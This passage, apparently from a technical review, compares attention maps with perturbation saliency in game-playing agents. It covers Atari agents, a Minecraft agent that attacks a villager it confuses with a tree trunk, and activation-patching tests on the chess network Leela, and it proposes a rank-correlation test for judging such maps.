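Other methods' scores also depended on the fill. In Pac-Man, black squares scored 3.08 for the Q-value when the test used black, but 0.54 when it used noise. Grey squares scored 0.32 with black and 2.98 with noise. A map can therefore look faithful largely because the method behind it alters the frame in a way that suits the test. Huber and colleagues also tuned every method's settings on this test, so the scores may be somewhat inflated. They conclude that researchers cannot rely on any single method to answer the general question of which region mattered most, and advise choosing one to suit a specific question.

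### Testing the stories people tell about maps

Even a faithful map needs interpreting. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. All 46 treated bright regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three claims had further experimental evidence, and none of these three was among the nine based on attention maps. Some of the 46 claims would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent in Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

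For their own tests, Atrey and colleagues used convolutional agents and ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the game state directly. Moving the bricks in ToyBox, unlike blurring the image, produces a proper game screen.

One study first examined the popular claim that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels in the wall. The saliency map was bright at a tunnel, consistent with this claim. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. The pattern also changed when they mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle. These results are evidence against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel. They don't show that the original map was wrong about the original frame, because the agent may have learned to use a tunnel in only one place.

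In saliency maps for Amidar, a maze game, the score display was often as bright as the player, which suggested that the agent uses the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, reset it now and then, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes hurt the agent's play, by different amounts, while the saliency of the display hardly changed. For perturbation saliency, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from −0.10 to −0.02. The map correctly showed that the score display affects this agent, but the display's brightness did not indicate how much a given change would hurt the agent's play.

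Atrey and colleagues last tested the impression that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player. They report no correlation, but the results in their appendix are less clear-cut for perturbation saliency. During normal play, its correlation with distance was between −0.19 and −0.32 for all five enemies, so nearer enemies were somewhat more salient. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation was close to zero for three of them, 0.13 (the wrong direction) for another, and −0.13 for the enemy with the most data, which is weak but in the expected direction. Most of the pattern in normal play therefore probably comes from something that changes along with distance.

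Huber and colleagues point out that a claim based on a saliency map can fail because the map is wrong or because the person reading it misinterprets it. For the claims about the tunnel and the score, misinterpretation seems more likely.

### Learned masks and object-level profiles

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) replaces fixed blurs with VisionMask, a network trained without changing the agent. For each frame, VisionMask produces one mask per action. It is trained to make the chosen action's mask keep only a small part of the frame that still leads the agent to choose that action. The rest of the frame, shown alone, should leave the agent undecided between all actions.

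The table shows two percentages: how often the agent chose the same action when it saw only what the map kept, and the insertion score.

| Environment | Same action, Greydanus | Same action, SARFA | Same action, VisionMask | Insertion, Greydanus | Insertion, SARFA | Insertion, VisionMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 16.9 | 16.9 | 95.9 | 20.2 | 21.4 | 67.6 |
| Enduro | 27.4 | 27.9 | 98.7 | 33.3 | 33.4 | 41.2 |
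| Seaquest | 44.6 | 44.8 | 99.6 | 7.9 | 8.7 | 34.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 46.1 | 42.4 | 98.7 | 14.2 | 15.6 | 62.8 |
| ViZDoom | 75.2 | 76.1 | 87.8 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 18.1 |
| Highway driving | 92.7 | 97.6 | 98.1 | 24.7 | 25.6 | 25.8 |

The first measure is close to VisionMask's training objective, so its lead there is unsurprising. The insertion results are better evidence, but the lead is tiny in ViZDoom and the driving simulator. Also, a part of the frame that is enough to produce an action may not be the part the agent relied on when it saw the whole frame, because several different parts might each be enough.

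The choice of fill also affected the scores here. In Super Mario Bros, filling the hidden area with the background gave an insertion score of 67.5, compared with 51.7 for black. Black did better on deletion, the opposite test.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, address the problem of hand-picked frames. They use "attention" to mean the share of saliency that falls on each object, not attention weights. They add up the saliency of each object's pixels, average over 50 fixed frames and track the result through training. Their main saliency maps use relevance propagation.

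In Breakout, the bricks ended up with about 60 per cent of the saliency for DQN and a related algorithm, but only about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO, which train a policy directly. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and the related algorithm lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall had little effect on any of the agents. Maps made with perturbation and with two gradient methods all showed the same differences between algorithms.

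They also built a two-ball version of Pong and tested which ball the trained agents chose when they could reach only one. The agents mostly chose the ball with the larger share of saliency, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change this.

This is a much better use of saliency than showing a few striking frames, because each profile led to a prediction that a separate experiment could have refuted. However, the methods agree on averages, so two of them can both assign more saliency to the bricks for DQN than for PPO and still disagree about any single frame.

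### From convolutional agents to transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional agents, some with a recurrent memory, and the method needs a few adjustments for transformers. In Lee and colleagues' Atari agent, blurring a spot near the border of a 14-pixel patch would alter several tokens at once. Covering one patch at a time instead gives one score per token, on the same grid as the attention map, and takes 144 runs for the agent's four frames.

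Perturbing a chess position requires removing or replacing pieces, because a chessboard has nothing to blur. Removing a king creates an illegal position. Removing a pawn can open a line for a bishop, so the measured effect combines the pawn's own importance with that of the new line. Puri and colleagues compared SARFA's maps with the pieces that human experts marked as important in chess puzzles. Huber and colleagues note that this comparison measures agreement with human reasoning, not with the agent's.

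With these adjustments, a bright spot is still a causal finding, since the program changed only that region and the output changed as a result. But the finding applies only to one kind of change in one frame. If blurring the ball lowers the logit of "left", the agent's output depends on those pixels, but the map doesn't show whether the agent tracks the ball, reacts to any small bright dot, or responds differently because the blurred image is unfamiliar. Perturbation saliency can therefore contradict an attention map, but it doesn't establish why the agent chose an action.

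## Do attention maps agree with perturbation saliency on the same agents?

Few researchers have made both kinds of map for the same agent. The closest study is George's master's thesis (finished in 2021, posted in 2023). He trained six Atari agents with different forms of attention, mapped their attention weights, and made saliency maps with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. For three of the six agents, the attention maps hardly changed during play, while the saliency maps followed the cars, the ball or the gap in the bricks.

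### Six Atari agents with both kinds of map

Three of the agents use a design that Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*. A convolutional network turns the frame into a grid of cells, each with a key and a value vector. The agent's memory of earlier steps produces four queries, one per head. Each head scores every cell's key against its query, applies a softmax over the grid and returns the weighted average of the cells' value vectors. The policy receives these four vectors but not the grid, so everything it gets from the current frame passes through attention. One of George's three agents keeps the recurrent memory of the original design. The other two use a transformer instead and differ from each other only in a shortcut that speeds up training.

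A fourth agent turns each frame into one token and attends only over time, so it has no spatial maps. The last two are vision transformers adapted from a video classifier, with 11 × 11 tokens per frame. The "divided" version attends over time and then over space, while the "joint" version attends over both at once.

| Agent | Pong (maximum 21) | Breakout | Attention maps | Saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
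| Bottleneck, recurrent memory | −20.2 | 66 | mostly static (Enduro) | oncoming cars, bends in the road |
| Bottleneck, transformer memory | 20.0 | 149 | mostly static, one head responds in Pong and Breakout | ball, tunnel entrance, bonus items |
| The same, faster training | 19.8 | 142 | mostly static, with the same exceptions | stronger as the ball nears the paddle |
| One token per frame | 20.4 | 149 | over time only, peaks near past events | respond to the game |
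| Divided vision transformer | 20.0 | 141 | some heads follow the ball, cars and bends | stronger as the ball nears the paddle |
| Joint vision transformer | 20.1 | 108 | fixed delays | also cover the upper half of the screen |

The recurrent bottleneck agent mastered only Enduro, a racing game. Its attention heads sometimes attended to the score display or its own car, but the brightest regions of its attention maps mostly stayed in one place. Yet blurring oncoming cars and bends in the road changed the policy most, and blurring the score changed the value estimate most.

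The conflict is clearest in Breakout. The bottleneck agent with a transformer memory dug tunnels through the corners of the wall, and its saliency map strongly highlighted the tunnel entrance. George looked for the same pattern in the attention maps and didn't find a convincing one. A single head responded to the game, with bright spots on the bricks, the paddle and the score. In Pong, one head brightened around the ball while the other three barely changed.

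The divided vision transformer did better. In Pong, one head attended to the opponent when there was no ball, and bright patches in several heads followed the ball once it appeared. In Enduro, one head attended to distant cars and another to the curve of the road. In Breakout, one head attended to both upper corners of the brick wall, where the agent was trying to tunnel.

However, that head marked the corners in every frame shown, as a head with a fixed pattern would. The saliency maps for the same agent were most active when the ball was low on the screen. Both kinds of map responded to the game, but they may still have marked different patches as important in a given frame.

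Attention maps also can't show a pattern George found with blurring. He reports that saliency grew as the ball approached the agent in the lower half of the screen and faded when the ball was in the upper half. (This fits Breakout better than Pong, where the paddles are at the sides.) Blurring can have almost no effect when no action matters much. Attention weights always sum to one, and George also rescaled every head to its own minimum and maximum, so each head has a fully bright patch in every frame. The two kinds of map can highlight the same places, but only saliency can show that nothing on the screen matters at the moment.

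The joint vision transformer attended to past frames at fixed delays. At step 373 of one Pong game, for example, one head attended mainly to frames 322, 331, 341, 351 and 363, which are 10 to 51 steps back. George suspects that the agent takes frames at a set delay and doesn't react to events. In the agent with one token per frame, the attention peaks instead stayed on the same events as those events moved further into the past.

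A saliency map of the current frame can't test his suspicion, because the attention in question falls on older frames. One would have to blur the frame 10 steps back, then the one 15 steps back, and compare how much each blur changes the action scores.

### How far the thesis can be trusted

George compared the maps by eye and did not measure how well they agreed. His figures show short sequences, though he also published videos. He used one random seed, so each result comes from a single training run.

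His vision transformers have only one attention layer, with four heads. He tried up to four layers in Pong, but the extra layers slowed training and improved play only slightly. Attention rollout and attention flow combine attention across layers, so with one layer the thesis can't show whether either would help in a deeper network.

The spatial maps of the divided agent are also averages over all 121 attending patches. This agent has no single output token; a linear layer with about 0.48 million of the network's 0.56 million parameters takes all the patches as input. That layer can give some patches far more influence on the action than others, but the average weights them equally. If the policy depended on a handful of patches near the paddle, their rows would make up only a few per cent of the map.

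All the spatial maps come from grids that follow a ResNet, a deep convolutional network. If it has the usual layout for such agents, with three stages of five convolutions and one pooling step each, a single cell can draw on a region 141 pixels wide, which is wider than the 84-pixel screen. Each cell probably depends mostly on the middle of its region, but a bright cell could still contain information about a car far away.

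### Why a bottleneck should bring the maps closer together

In a bottleneck, the policy's only access to the current frame is the weighted average

answer = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ

where αⱼ is the attention weight of cell j and vⱼ is its value vector. In self-attention, a residual connection adds each token's earlier content:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Two agents' attention maps can be equally dark at the ball even though hiding it affects the agents very differently. Suppose every head gives the ball's cell a weight of 0.02, and the ball would add 5 to the logit of "left" at full weight. In a bottleneck whose output feeds the logit directly, hiding the ball lowers the logit by about 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. In the divided vision transformer, the ball's token also reaches the final layer through the residual connection. If the token adds 5 to the logit through that connection, hiding the ball lowers the logit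 by about 5.

A bottleneck therefore lets us conclude, as self-attention doesn't, that a dark cell has little effect on the policy. This can fail when part of the frame is hidden, because covering a cell with a black square changes its key as well as its value. If the new key happens to match a query, the cell gets a large weight.

Perturbing a cell that is bright in the attention map may not change the policy's output, either because the cell's value vector is the same with or without the object, or because the policy ignores that part of the attention output.

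### Mott and colleagues' comparison

Mott and colleagues made saliency maps for their own agent, which has a recurrent network and no self-attention. Its median score over the Atari games was 407 per cent of human level, compared with 285 per cent for an ordinary convolutional agent. They let the agent play more than 200 frames and then applied the blurring method to the last one, using changes in the action probabilities instead of the logits.

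The saliency maps reportedly correspond well to the attention maps. In Ms. Pac-Man, the policy's saliency was concentrated around the player and matched one attention head. The value's saliency matched another head, which attended to paths further ahead. For the ordinary convolutional agent, the value's saliency was mostly on the score.

This comparison was also made by eye. Finding one head out of four that resembles a given saliency map is fairly easy, especially if both are bright around the player. A map that marked only Pac-Man in every frame might have matched the policy's saliency just as well.

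Two other experiments in the paper are more convincing. In one, Mott and colleagues set all attention weights below 10 per cent of each head's maximum to zero, rescaled the rest and let the agent play. Its performance did not fall in Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest or Space Invaders, so it evidently could do without the low-weight cells, even with all of them removed at once. The test is weaker for heads that spread their weight widely, because few of their cells fall below the threshold.

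In the other experiment, they pasted a fish into the Seaquest image at a time and place where none appeared during training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish was only in the image, so the shot couldn't destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again.

The paper also describes a case where the two kinds of map should disagree. In Breakout, the agent attended to a point on the ball's expected path and moved once the ball reached it. Mott and colleagues call this a trip wire. Before the ball arrives, the point is empty, so blurring it changes nothing and the saliency map is dark there, even though the attention map is bright. The agent may still be using the fact that the ball has not arrived. Painting a ball at that point would be a fairer test than blurring the area.

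### Why did George's bottleneck agents have static maps?

The bottleneck argument predicts the best agreement for George's first three agents, but they showed the worst. The argument may still be right, because it applies to grid cells, and a cell can contain information from many places on the screen.

Based on the filter sizes in their appendix, each of Mott and colleagues' cells draws on about 36 pixels of the frame's 160-pixel width, although a recurrent layer before attention also carries older information across the grid. George's cells may draw on the whole screen. If they do, a head could take its information from the same cell in every frame and still provide the position of an oncoming car. The static attention map and the moving saliency map would then both be correct.

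The design can also easily produce static maps. In Mott and colleagues' agent, each key has 8 numbers that depend on the image and 64 that encode only the cell's position. If a query puts most of its weight on the position numbers and changes little between steps, the head attends to the same place regardless of what is there. Some chess heads keep the same patterns from one board position to the next for a similar reason.

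George also trained his agents for far fewer steps, 10 to 60 million compared with the 2 billion Mott and colleagues report for the agents in one of their experiments. But lack of training can't fully explain the result, since his two bottleneck agents with a transformer memory played Pong almost perfectly.

The divided vision transformer's maps may change more during play simply because its self-attention takes both queries and keys from the image, so a moving ball changes both, whereas the bottleneck agents take their queries from memory. A map that changes more with the game is therefore not necessarily a better guide to the policy, and nobody has measured whether it is in these agents.

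Replacing the ResNet with a plain projection of separate patches would help explain the static maps. If a bottleneck agent's attention then began to follow the cars, the maps were probably static because each cell had a wide receptive field.

### Agreement with human gaze is a different test

In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) made a quantitative comparison, but it was between attention and people's eye movements. They added an attention module to convolutional agents that multiplies the features at each location by a learned number, and these numbers don't sum to one. They then ran the agents on recorded human games and compared the attention maps with where the players had looked.

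One of their measures, normalized scanpath saliency, rescales the map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points people looked at. A result of 1 means those points were, on average, one standard deviation brighter than the average pixel. Another measure, shuffled AUC, is how often the map is brighter at a point people looked at in this frame than at one they looked at in a different frame, with 0.5 being chance. The table shows shuffled AUC for two of their own designs, "sparse" and "dense", and two older ones.

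| Agent | Breakout | Enduro | Ms. Pac-Man | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAQN | 0.758 | 0.527 | 0.604 | 0.502 | 0.679 |
| RS-PPO | 0.654 | 0.552 | 0.629 | 0.629 | 0.678 |
| Sparse | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0.520 | 0.453 | 0.656 |
| Dense | 0.698 | 0.579 | 0.610 | 0.693 | 0.419 |

Nikulin and colleagues write that all the models did better than random, but the table contains two values below 0.5. The dense agent's normalized scanpath saliency was also below chance in Ms. Pac-Man (−0.136) and Space Invaders (−0.230).

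In Enduro, the sparse agent had the best scanpath score of all, 1.588, but its shuffled AUC was only 0.530, probably because players watch roughly the same part of the road most of the time. A fixed bright area in that spot gets a high scanpath score, but it doesn't raise shuffled AUC because people look there in other frames too. Any comparison of attention with saliency needs a similar control for areas that are bright in most frames.

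Human gaze can't replace perturbation saliency because it doesn't depend on the agent. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, so they have to move their eyes, whereas the agent receives every pixel at once. If an agent relied on the score display and ignored the ball, a perfect map of that agent would match human gaze badly, while a wrong map that followed the ball would match it well.

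The results also show that an agent can play better without matching human gaze more closely. The sparse agent outscored the dense one in all five games (2,440 to 1,368 in Seaquest, for example), but the dense agent had the higher shuffled AUC in four of them.

### No direct test of rollout, flow or gradients

A limited search found no study that compares attention rollout, attention flow or gradient-weighted attention with perturbation saliency on a game-playing policy with several attention layers, although suitable agents exist. Catformer, which Mao and colleagues compared with their own agent, would be interesting to test because it played well despite disorganised attention maps. However, they judged those maps by eye.

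Manchin, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works*, decided against perturbation for their self-attention agents. Each input is a stack of four frames, and they judged that blurring all of it would take too much computation. They used a form of Grad-CAM instead. In one sequence, their map is bright where an enemy was last visible, although the enemy is missing from the latest frame. They take this as evidence that the agent uses the earlier frames. Blurring that spot in all four frames would have tested this.

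The extra computation is not a strong objection for a modest sample of frames. Treating each of the four frames separately would increase the number of runs in Greydanus and colleagues' method from 256 to 1,024. Researchers who explain image classifiers often use several thousand runs.

### Indirect evidence from image classifiers

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained a small vision transformer, with 12 layers of 3 heads each, to sort images of semiconductor wafers into nine classes by defect pattern. Each image is 64 pixels wide and divided into 256 patches.

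The maps were tested by deletion and insertion, with hidden pixels set to zero and the probability of the predicted class recorded. Better maps score lower on deletion and higher on insertion.

On the wafers, rollout had a deletion score of 0.211, averaged over three training runs. The last layer's attention alone scored 0.367. In single-run comparisons, rollout scored 0.221 and a random order scored 0.480. Grad-CAM on the same network scored 0.492, no better than random. So rollout found pixels that mattered, and combining the layers helped.

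RISE, a perturbation method that covers many random areas at once, did better still, scoring 0.093 for deletion and 0.818 for insertion, against 0.221 and 0.689 for rollout. The attention map therefore missed some of what a direct test of the network found. Rollout also did much worse than Deiseroth and colleagues' perturbation method in language and image-text models with a causal mask.

On photographs of manufactured products, where the network had to say whether an item was defective, the results were different:

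| Method | Wafers, deletion | Products, deletion | Products, overlap with the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's attention | 0.367 | 0.857 | not listed |
| Rollout | 0.211 | 0.770 | 0.244 |
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 | 0.116 |

Overlap is the area shared by the map's bright region and the real defect, divided by their combined area. Rollout's map overlapped the defect more than RISE's did, but deleting rollout's highest-ranked pixels changed the prediction less than deleting RISE's. The same could easily happen in a game, where an attention map could cover the ball accurately but poorly identify what changes the agent's move.

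The perturbation method was not reliable either. When Jia and colleagues used a finer grid of masks on the product photographs, RISE's deletion score rose from 0.656 to 0.989, and an even finer grid gave 0.914. Both are worse than rollout's 0.770, although these checks used only 50 images. Low agreement between an attention map and a single perturbation map could therefore be due to problems with the perturbation map.

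Rollout's deletion score also depended on what replaced the deleted pixels. It rose from 0.221 to 0.693 when Jia and colleagues blurred pixels on the wafers instead of setting them to zero. Rollout on the vision transformer had beaten Grad-CAM on three other networks with zeros, but it lost to two of them with blur. They suggest that blurring a small cluster of defects leaves enough of it for the network to recognise.

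This study is only loosely relevant to games because a wafer has one label, while a policy may switch between actions several times a second. Jia and colleagues also scored each map against the network's output and did not correlate rollout with RISE patch by patch, so their scores don't measure how similar the two maps are, even for classifiers.

### A test that could settle the question

A good test needs a policy with several attention layers and separate patches. Lee and colleagues' Atari network would be suitable, since it takes four frames of 36 patches each as input.

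1. Let the agent play many games and choose 1,000 frames at random, spread over as many games as possible.
2. For each frame, make the attention maps (last layer, rollout, flow and gradient-weighted attention) from the row of the output token. Fix the rules for combining heads in advance. If the test includes single heads, choose them on half of the games and test them on the other half.
3. Cover one patch at a time and record the change in the log-odds of the chosen action. Cover the same patch in all four frames together as well, because the network can often recover a hidden object from the other three. This takes 144 + 36 = 180 runs per frame.
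4. Repeat with another filling, such as the average background of the game in place of a blur.
5. Compute the rank correlation between each attention map and each perturbation map on the same patches.

If n patches have no ties, and d is the difference between a patch's two ranks, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here is an invented Breakout frame with six patches:

| Patch | Attention weight | Rank | Change in log-odds | Rank | d² |
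|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score display | 0.30 | 1 | 0.02 | 5 | 16 |
| Ball | 0.25 | 2 | 1.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Paddle | 0.20 | 3 | 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| Bricks | 0.12 | 4 | 0.30 | 3 | 1 |
| Side wall | 0.08 | 5 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 |
| Empty space | 0.05 | 6 | 0.00 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/210 = 0.43. One misplaced patch, the score display, accounts for the whole gap between 0.43 and 1. With only six patches, a random order would give a correlation at least this high about one time in five.

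A fixed map that uses the same order in every frame (paddle, bricks, ball, score, wall, empty space) has squared differences that add up to 8, which gives ρ = 0.77. This is higher than the attention map's 0.43, even though the fixed map ignores the frame. Without this comparison, a reader might take 0.43 as modest support for the attention map.

The test therefore needs several controls:

- a map that is brightest at the centre of the screen and fades towards the edges
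- the agent's average attention map over all frames, which would expose static heads
- a randomly chosen head
- the same architecture before training
- the correlation between the two perturbation maps with different fillings

The correlation between two perturbation maps of the same agent sets a practical limit on how closely an attention map can be expected to match either one. If the two correlate at only 0.6, it would be unreasonable to expect an attention map to reach 0.9 with either. A comparison with an untrained network should use that network's own perturbation maps as well as its own attention maps, because an object that stands out from the background may affect both kinds of map before the agent has learned anything.

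On real screens, most patches are background with effects close to zero, so their order is mostly noise. Two maps can therefore agree on the ball and the paddle and still have a low rank correlation over all 36 patches. A useful second measure is the share of the top five patches that both maps have in common. By chance, it would average 5/36, or about 14 per cent.

#### Deletion and insertion for actions

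Deletion and insertion check the attention map directly against the policy, with many patches covered at once. Suppose the chosen action in the example has a probability of 0.9. Covering the ball lowers it to 0.4, covering the paddle as well lowers it to 0.3, and covering the bricks after that makes no further difference. Covering the score display has no effect. Covering three patches in the perturbation map's order (ball, paddle, bricks) gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which average 0.475. The attention map's order (score, ball, paddle) gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, which average 0.625. The attention map does worse because it ranks the score display first.

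An agent must still act when the screen is blank, and it may always choose "left" in that case. In frames where it originally chose "left", the probability of that action could then stay high or even rise as the test removes more of the screen, however good the map is. The analysis should therefore report separate results for frames where the agent's original action differs from its blank-screen action. It should also fill the removed areas with something other than the filling used to make the perturbation map, so that the map doesn't gain an advantage from matching the test.

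#### Splitting the frames by certainty

Researchers should also split the results by how certain the policy is, for example into frames where the chosen action has a probability below 0.6, between 0.6 and 0.95, and above 0.95. Saliency based on probabilities, like that of Mott and colleagues, shrinks when the policy is nearly certain, as do gradients of probabilities. Log-odds avoid this problem, but when the policy is nearly certain, several parts of the frame may each be enough to support the same action, so covering any one of them changes little. Certainty also matters when researchers intervene on the attention of the Minecraft agent VPT.

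An agent may be uncertain because it faces a close decision that depends on a small detail, or because the ball is far away and no action matters yet. In the first case the perturbation map should have a few strong patches, while in the second it will be nearly flat and its ranking of patches mostly noise. Recording the largest change in log-odds for each frame distinguishes the two cases. Atari agents spend much of their time waiting for something to happen, so an average over all frames could hide close agreement between the attention and perturbation maps in the decisions that affect the game.

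Patches with high attention and no measured effect should be checked separately, since some may affect the policy only when an object appears in them. One can paste a ball or an enemy into each of these patches and compare the change in log-odds with the change from pasting the same object into an equally empty patch with low attention.

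## Do interventions on attention heads confirm what the maps suggest?

Interventions confirm some of what the maps suggest. In the chess network Leela, zeroing a single attention weight can make the best move much less likely, and heads that researchers chose by reading maps did affect the move. In the Minecraft agent VPT, researchers have found striking patterns in the maps but tested few of them. Testing a claim about one head requires changing that head while keeping the screen the same, because covering part of the screen changes the input to every head.

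### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation sets an internal component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and compares the action scores before and after. The two choices can give very different results. Suppose a head in a Breakout policy adds between 4.9 and 5.1 to the logit of "left", with an average of 5, whatever is on the screen. Zeroing the head lowers that logit by about 5, while replacing its output with the average changes the logit by at most 0.1.

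An intervention can change a whole head, one number in a head's output, or one attention weight. Zeroing one attention weight tests a raw map most directly, because each cell of the map is one of these weights.

Activation patching swaps in a value from another input instead:

1. Run the network on a clean input, such as a frame with the ball on the left.
2. Run it on a corrupted input that differs in one detail, such as the same frame with the ball on the right, and save the internal values.
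3. Run the clean input again, but replace one component's output with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the action scores move towards those of the corrupted input.

Suppose the logit for "left" is 2 higher than the logit for "right" in the clean frame and 2 lower in the corrupted one. If patching one head from the corrupted frame into the clean one puts "left" 1 below "right", that head alone produces 3 of the 4 logits of difference. The two frames differ only in the ball's position, so the head must carry information about the ball, whereas ablation would show only that the head affects the logits.

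Patching also works in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one. The result is then the share of the original lead that comes back:

restored share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Like gradients and perturbation saliency, both methods can overlook a component that has a backup.

### A Minecraft agent with six seconds of memory

VPT has about 250 million parameters and plays Minecraft from the screen image with a keyboard and mouse. It learned first from 70,000 hours of videos of people playing, then by reinforcement learning, with a diamond pickaxe as the final goal. It reaches that goal in about 2 per cent of episodes, taking 3 to 10 minutes. Yet its transformer, with 4 layers of 16 heads each, attends over only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) looked for clues to how VPT keeps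 track of such a long task.

Each head gives one weight to each frame, so the maps show which frames get attention but not which parts of the screen. Jucys and colleagues took the highest weight that any of the 64 heads gave to each past frame and plotted the result over the first 1,000 frames of an episode. The three or four most recent frames always had high weights, and certain key-frames kept high weights as they moved further into the past. One key-frame showed a dirt block that the agent had just destroyed, and another showed the message for making a stone pickaxe. The team suggests that key-frames help the agent recognise which stage it has reached, but calls this speculative.

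They did test whether the agent needs its memory. When they reset the memory at every step, the agent barely reached a tree, chopped a single log and never crafted anything. This shows that past frames matter, but not that the key-frames do. A better test of the key-frames would be to replace only a key-frame's stored vectors with those of an ordinary frame.

Some single heads have very regular patterns. Head 1.2 (head 2 of layer 1, counting both from 0) attends mostly to every fourth frame. The pattern remained when Jucys and colleagues showed the agent the first frame of an episode 1,000 times in a row, so it doesn't depend on changes on the screen. The agent swings its arm every four frames when it attacks, so the head may have learned an interval that was useful in training, although the paper doesn't test this.

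Other heads do respond to the game. Head 2.2 switches its attention to the current frame when the agent looks up to chop the logs above it, but not when it looks down shortly afterwards. Head 0.8 attends to the previous frame whenever the inventory is open. When the team inserted a single picture of the inventory at step 50, head 0.1 attended mainly to that frame for most of the time it stayed in memory. The insertion still changed the action probabilities by around 0.1 per cent after the frame had left the 128-frame window, so some information outlasted the window.

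### 8,192 ablations for every frame

For their main ablation experiment, Jucys and colleagues recorded a 300-frame episode and replayed it to the agent. The same frames always produce the same action probabilities, so any change in them comes from the ablation. Each of the 64 heads outputs 128 numbers. The researchers zeroed these one at a time, for 8,192 ablations per frame, and recorded the probability of attacking.

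In layer 0, head 0.9 had the largest effects in the frame that Jucys and colleagues display. This agrees with an earlier study by Joseph and colleagues (2023), who replaced whole heads with their averages. According to Jucys and colleagues, that study found that ablating head 0.9 clearly changed the logits for attacking relative to other actions, but the agent completed its tasks as well as before.

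Head 0.9 attends to the previous frame, except when the inventory opens or closes. Nothing in that pattern suggests a connection with attacking, so a reader would not have picked out this head from the attention map alone.

Over the whole episode, the ablations had a noticeable effect only when the agent was uncertain whether to attack. When its probability of attacking was near 0 or 100 per cent, ablating even the most influential of the 8,192 outputs had almost no effect. Jucys and colleagues argue that this isn't simply because probabilities flatten out at the extremes, since log probabilities give an almost identical picture. But log probabilities also flatten out when the probability is close to 100 per cent. The table shows the effect of an ablation that lowers the log-odds of attacking by 1.

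| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99.97% | −0.0002 | −0.0002 |
| 50% | 26.9% | −0.23 | −0.62 |
| 0.01% | 0.004% | −0.00006 | −1.00 |

The log-odds change equally in all three rows, but both measures barely change in the first. The log probability changes noticeably in the last row, and Jucys and colleagues found some effect on it near 0 per cent, at the start of the episode. The ablations may therefore shift the agent's scores even when it is certain, and plotting log-odds would show whether they do. The researchers' conclusion about the agent's behaviour still holds, because attacking with a probability of 99.97 per cent instead of 99.99 per cent makes no practical difference.

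The experiment also changes only one number at a time. Ablating several heads together could have a large effect even on a confident decision.

### The villager mistaken for a tree

The paper's most memorable result came from testing the agent's behaviour rather than reading maps. Image-recognition networks often rely on incidental features, so Jucys and colleagues looked for situations where VPT might confuse a villager in brown clothes with a tree trunk. In ordinary villages it sometimes attacked villagers standing under leaves, but the villagers quickly ran away. The team then used invisible blocks to trap a villager under some leaves and logs. In roughly 30 per cent of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

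VPT's attention maps couldn't have revealed this confusion because they have no spatial detail. Maps based on pixel gradients hinted at it, because from a distance they were brighter on a tree's foliage than on its trunk. But with a real tree and the villager both in view, they were slightly brighter on the tree. None of these maps would have led anyone to predict the attack.

As a possible fix, the team let the agent attack only when its probability of attacking was at least 99 per cent. The agent left the villager alone and still chopped a tree, but later got stuck trying to dig through grass.

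Behavioural tests are slow, however, because the agent chooses its actions partly at random. In one test, the team gave the agent enough logs to make a crafting table, and on the first try it dropped them and went looking for trees. The team needed more than 500 episodes, each taking about 15 minutes of processor time, to see this again.

### How Leela looks ahead

Chess allows more precise tests, because its rules let researchers predict which squares should matter. Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela's network considers future moves, using about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a much smaller network doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If each player's turn counts as one move, the first move's target square is g6 and the third's is h4.

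For each puzzle, they made a corrupted position by adding or removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They chose changes that made Leela abandon the correct move but hardly affected the smaller network's output. They then patched one square in one layer at a time. The next table includes this test and two later ones on attention weights.

| Intervention | Fall in the log-odds of the correct move |
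|---|---|
| Patch the third move's target square in layer 10 | 1.88 on average |
| Patch the most influential other square in layer 10 | 0.55 on average |
| Zero one attention weight in one head | more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles |
| Zero weights on the third move's target square in the matching piece heads | at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles |

The second row excludes the first move's target square and the corrupted square. A fall of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent.

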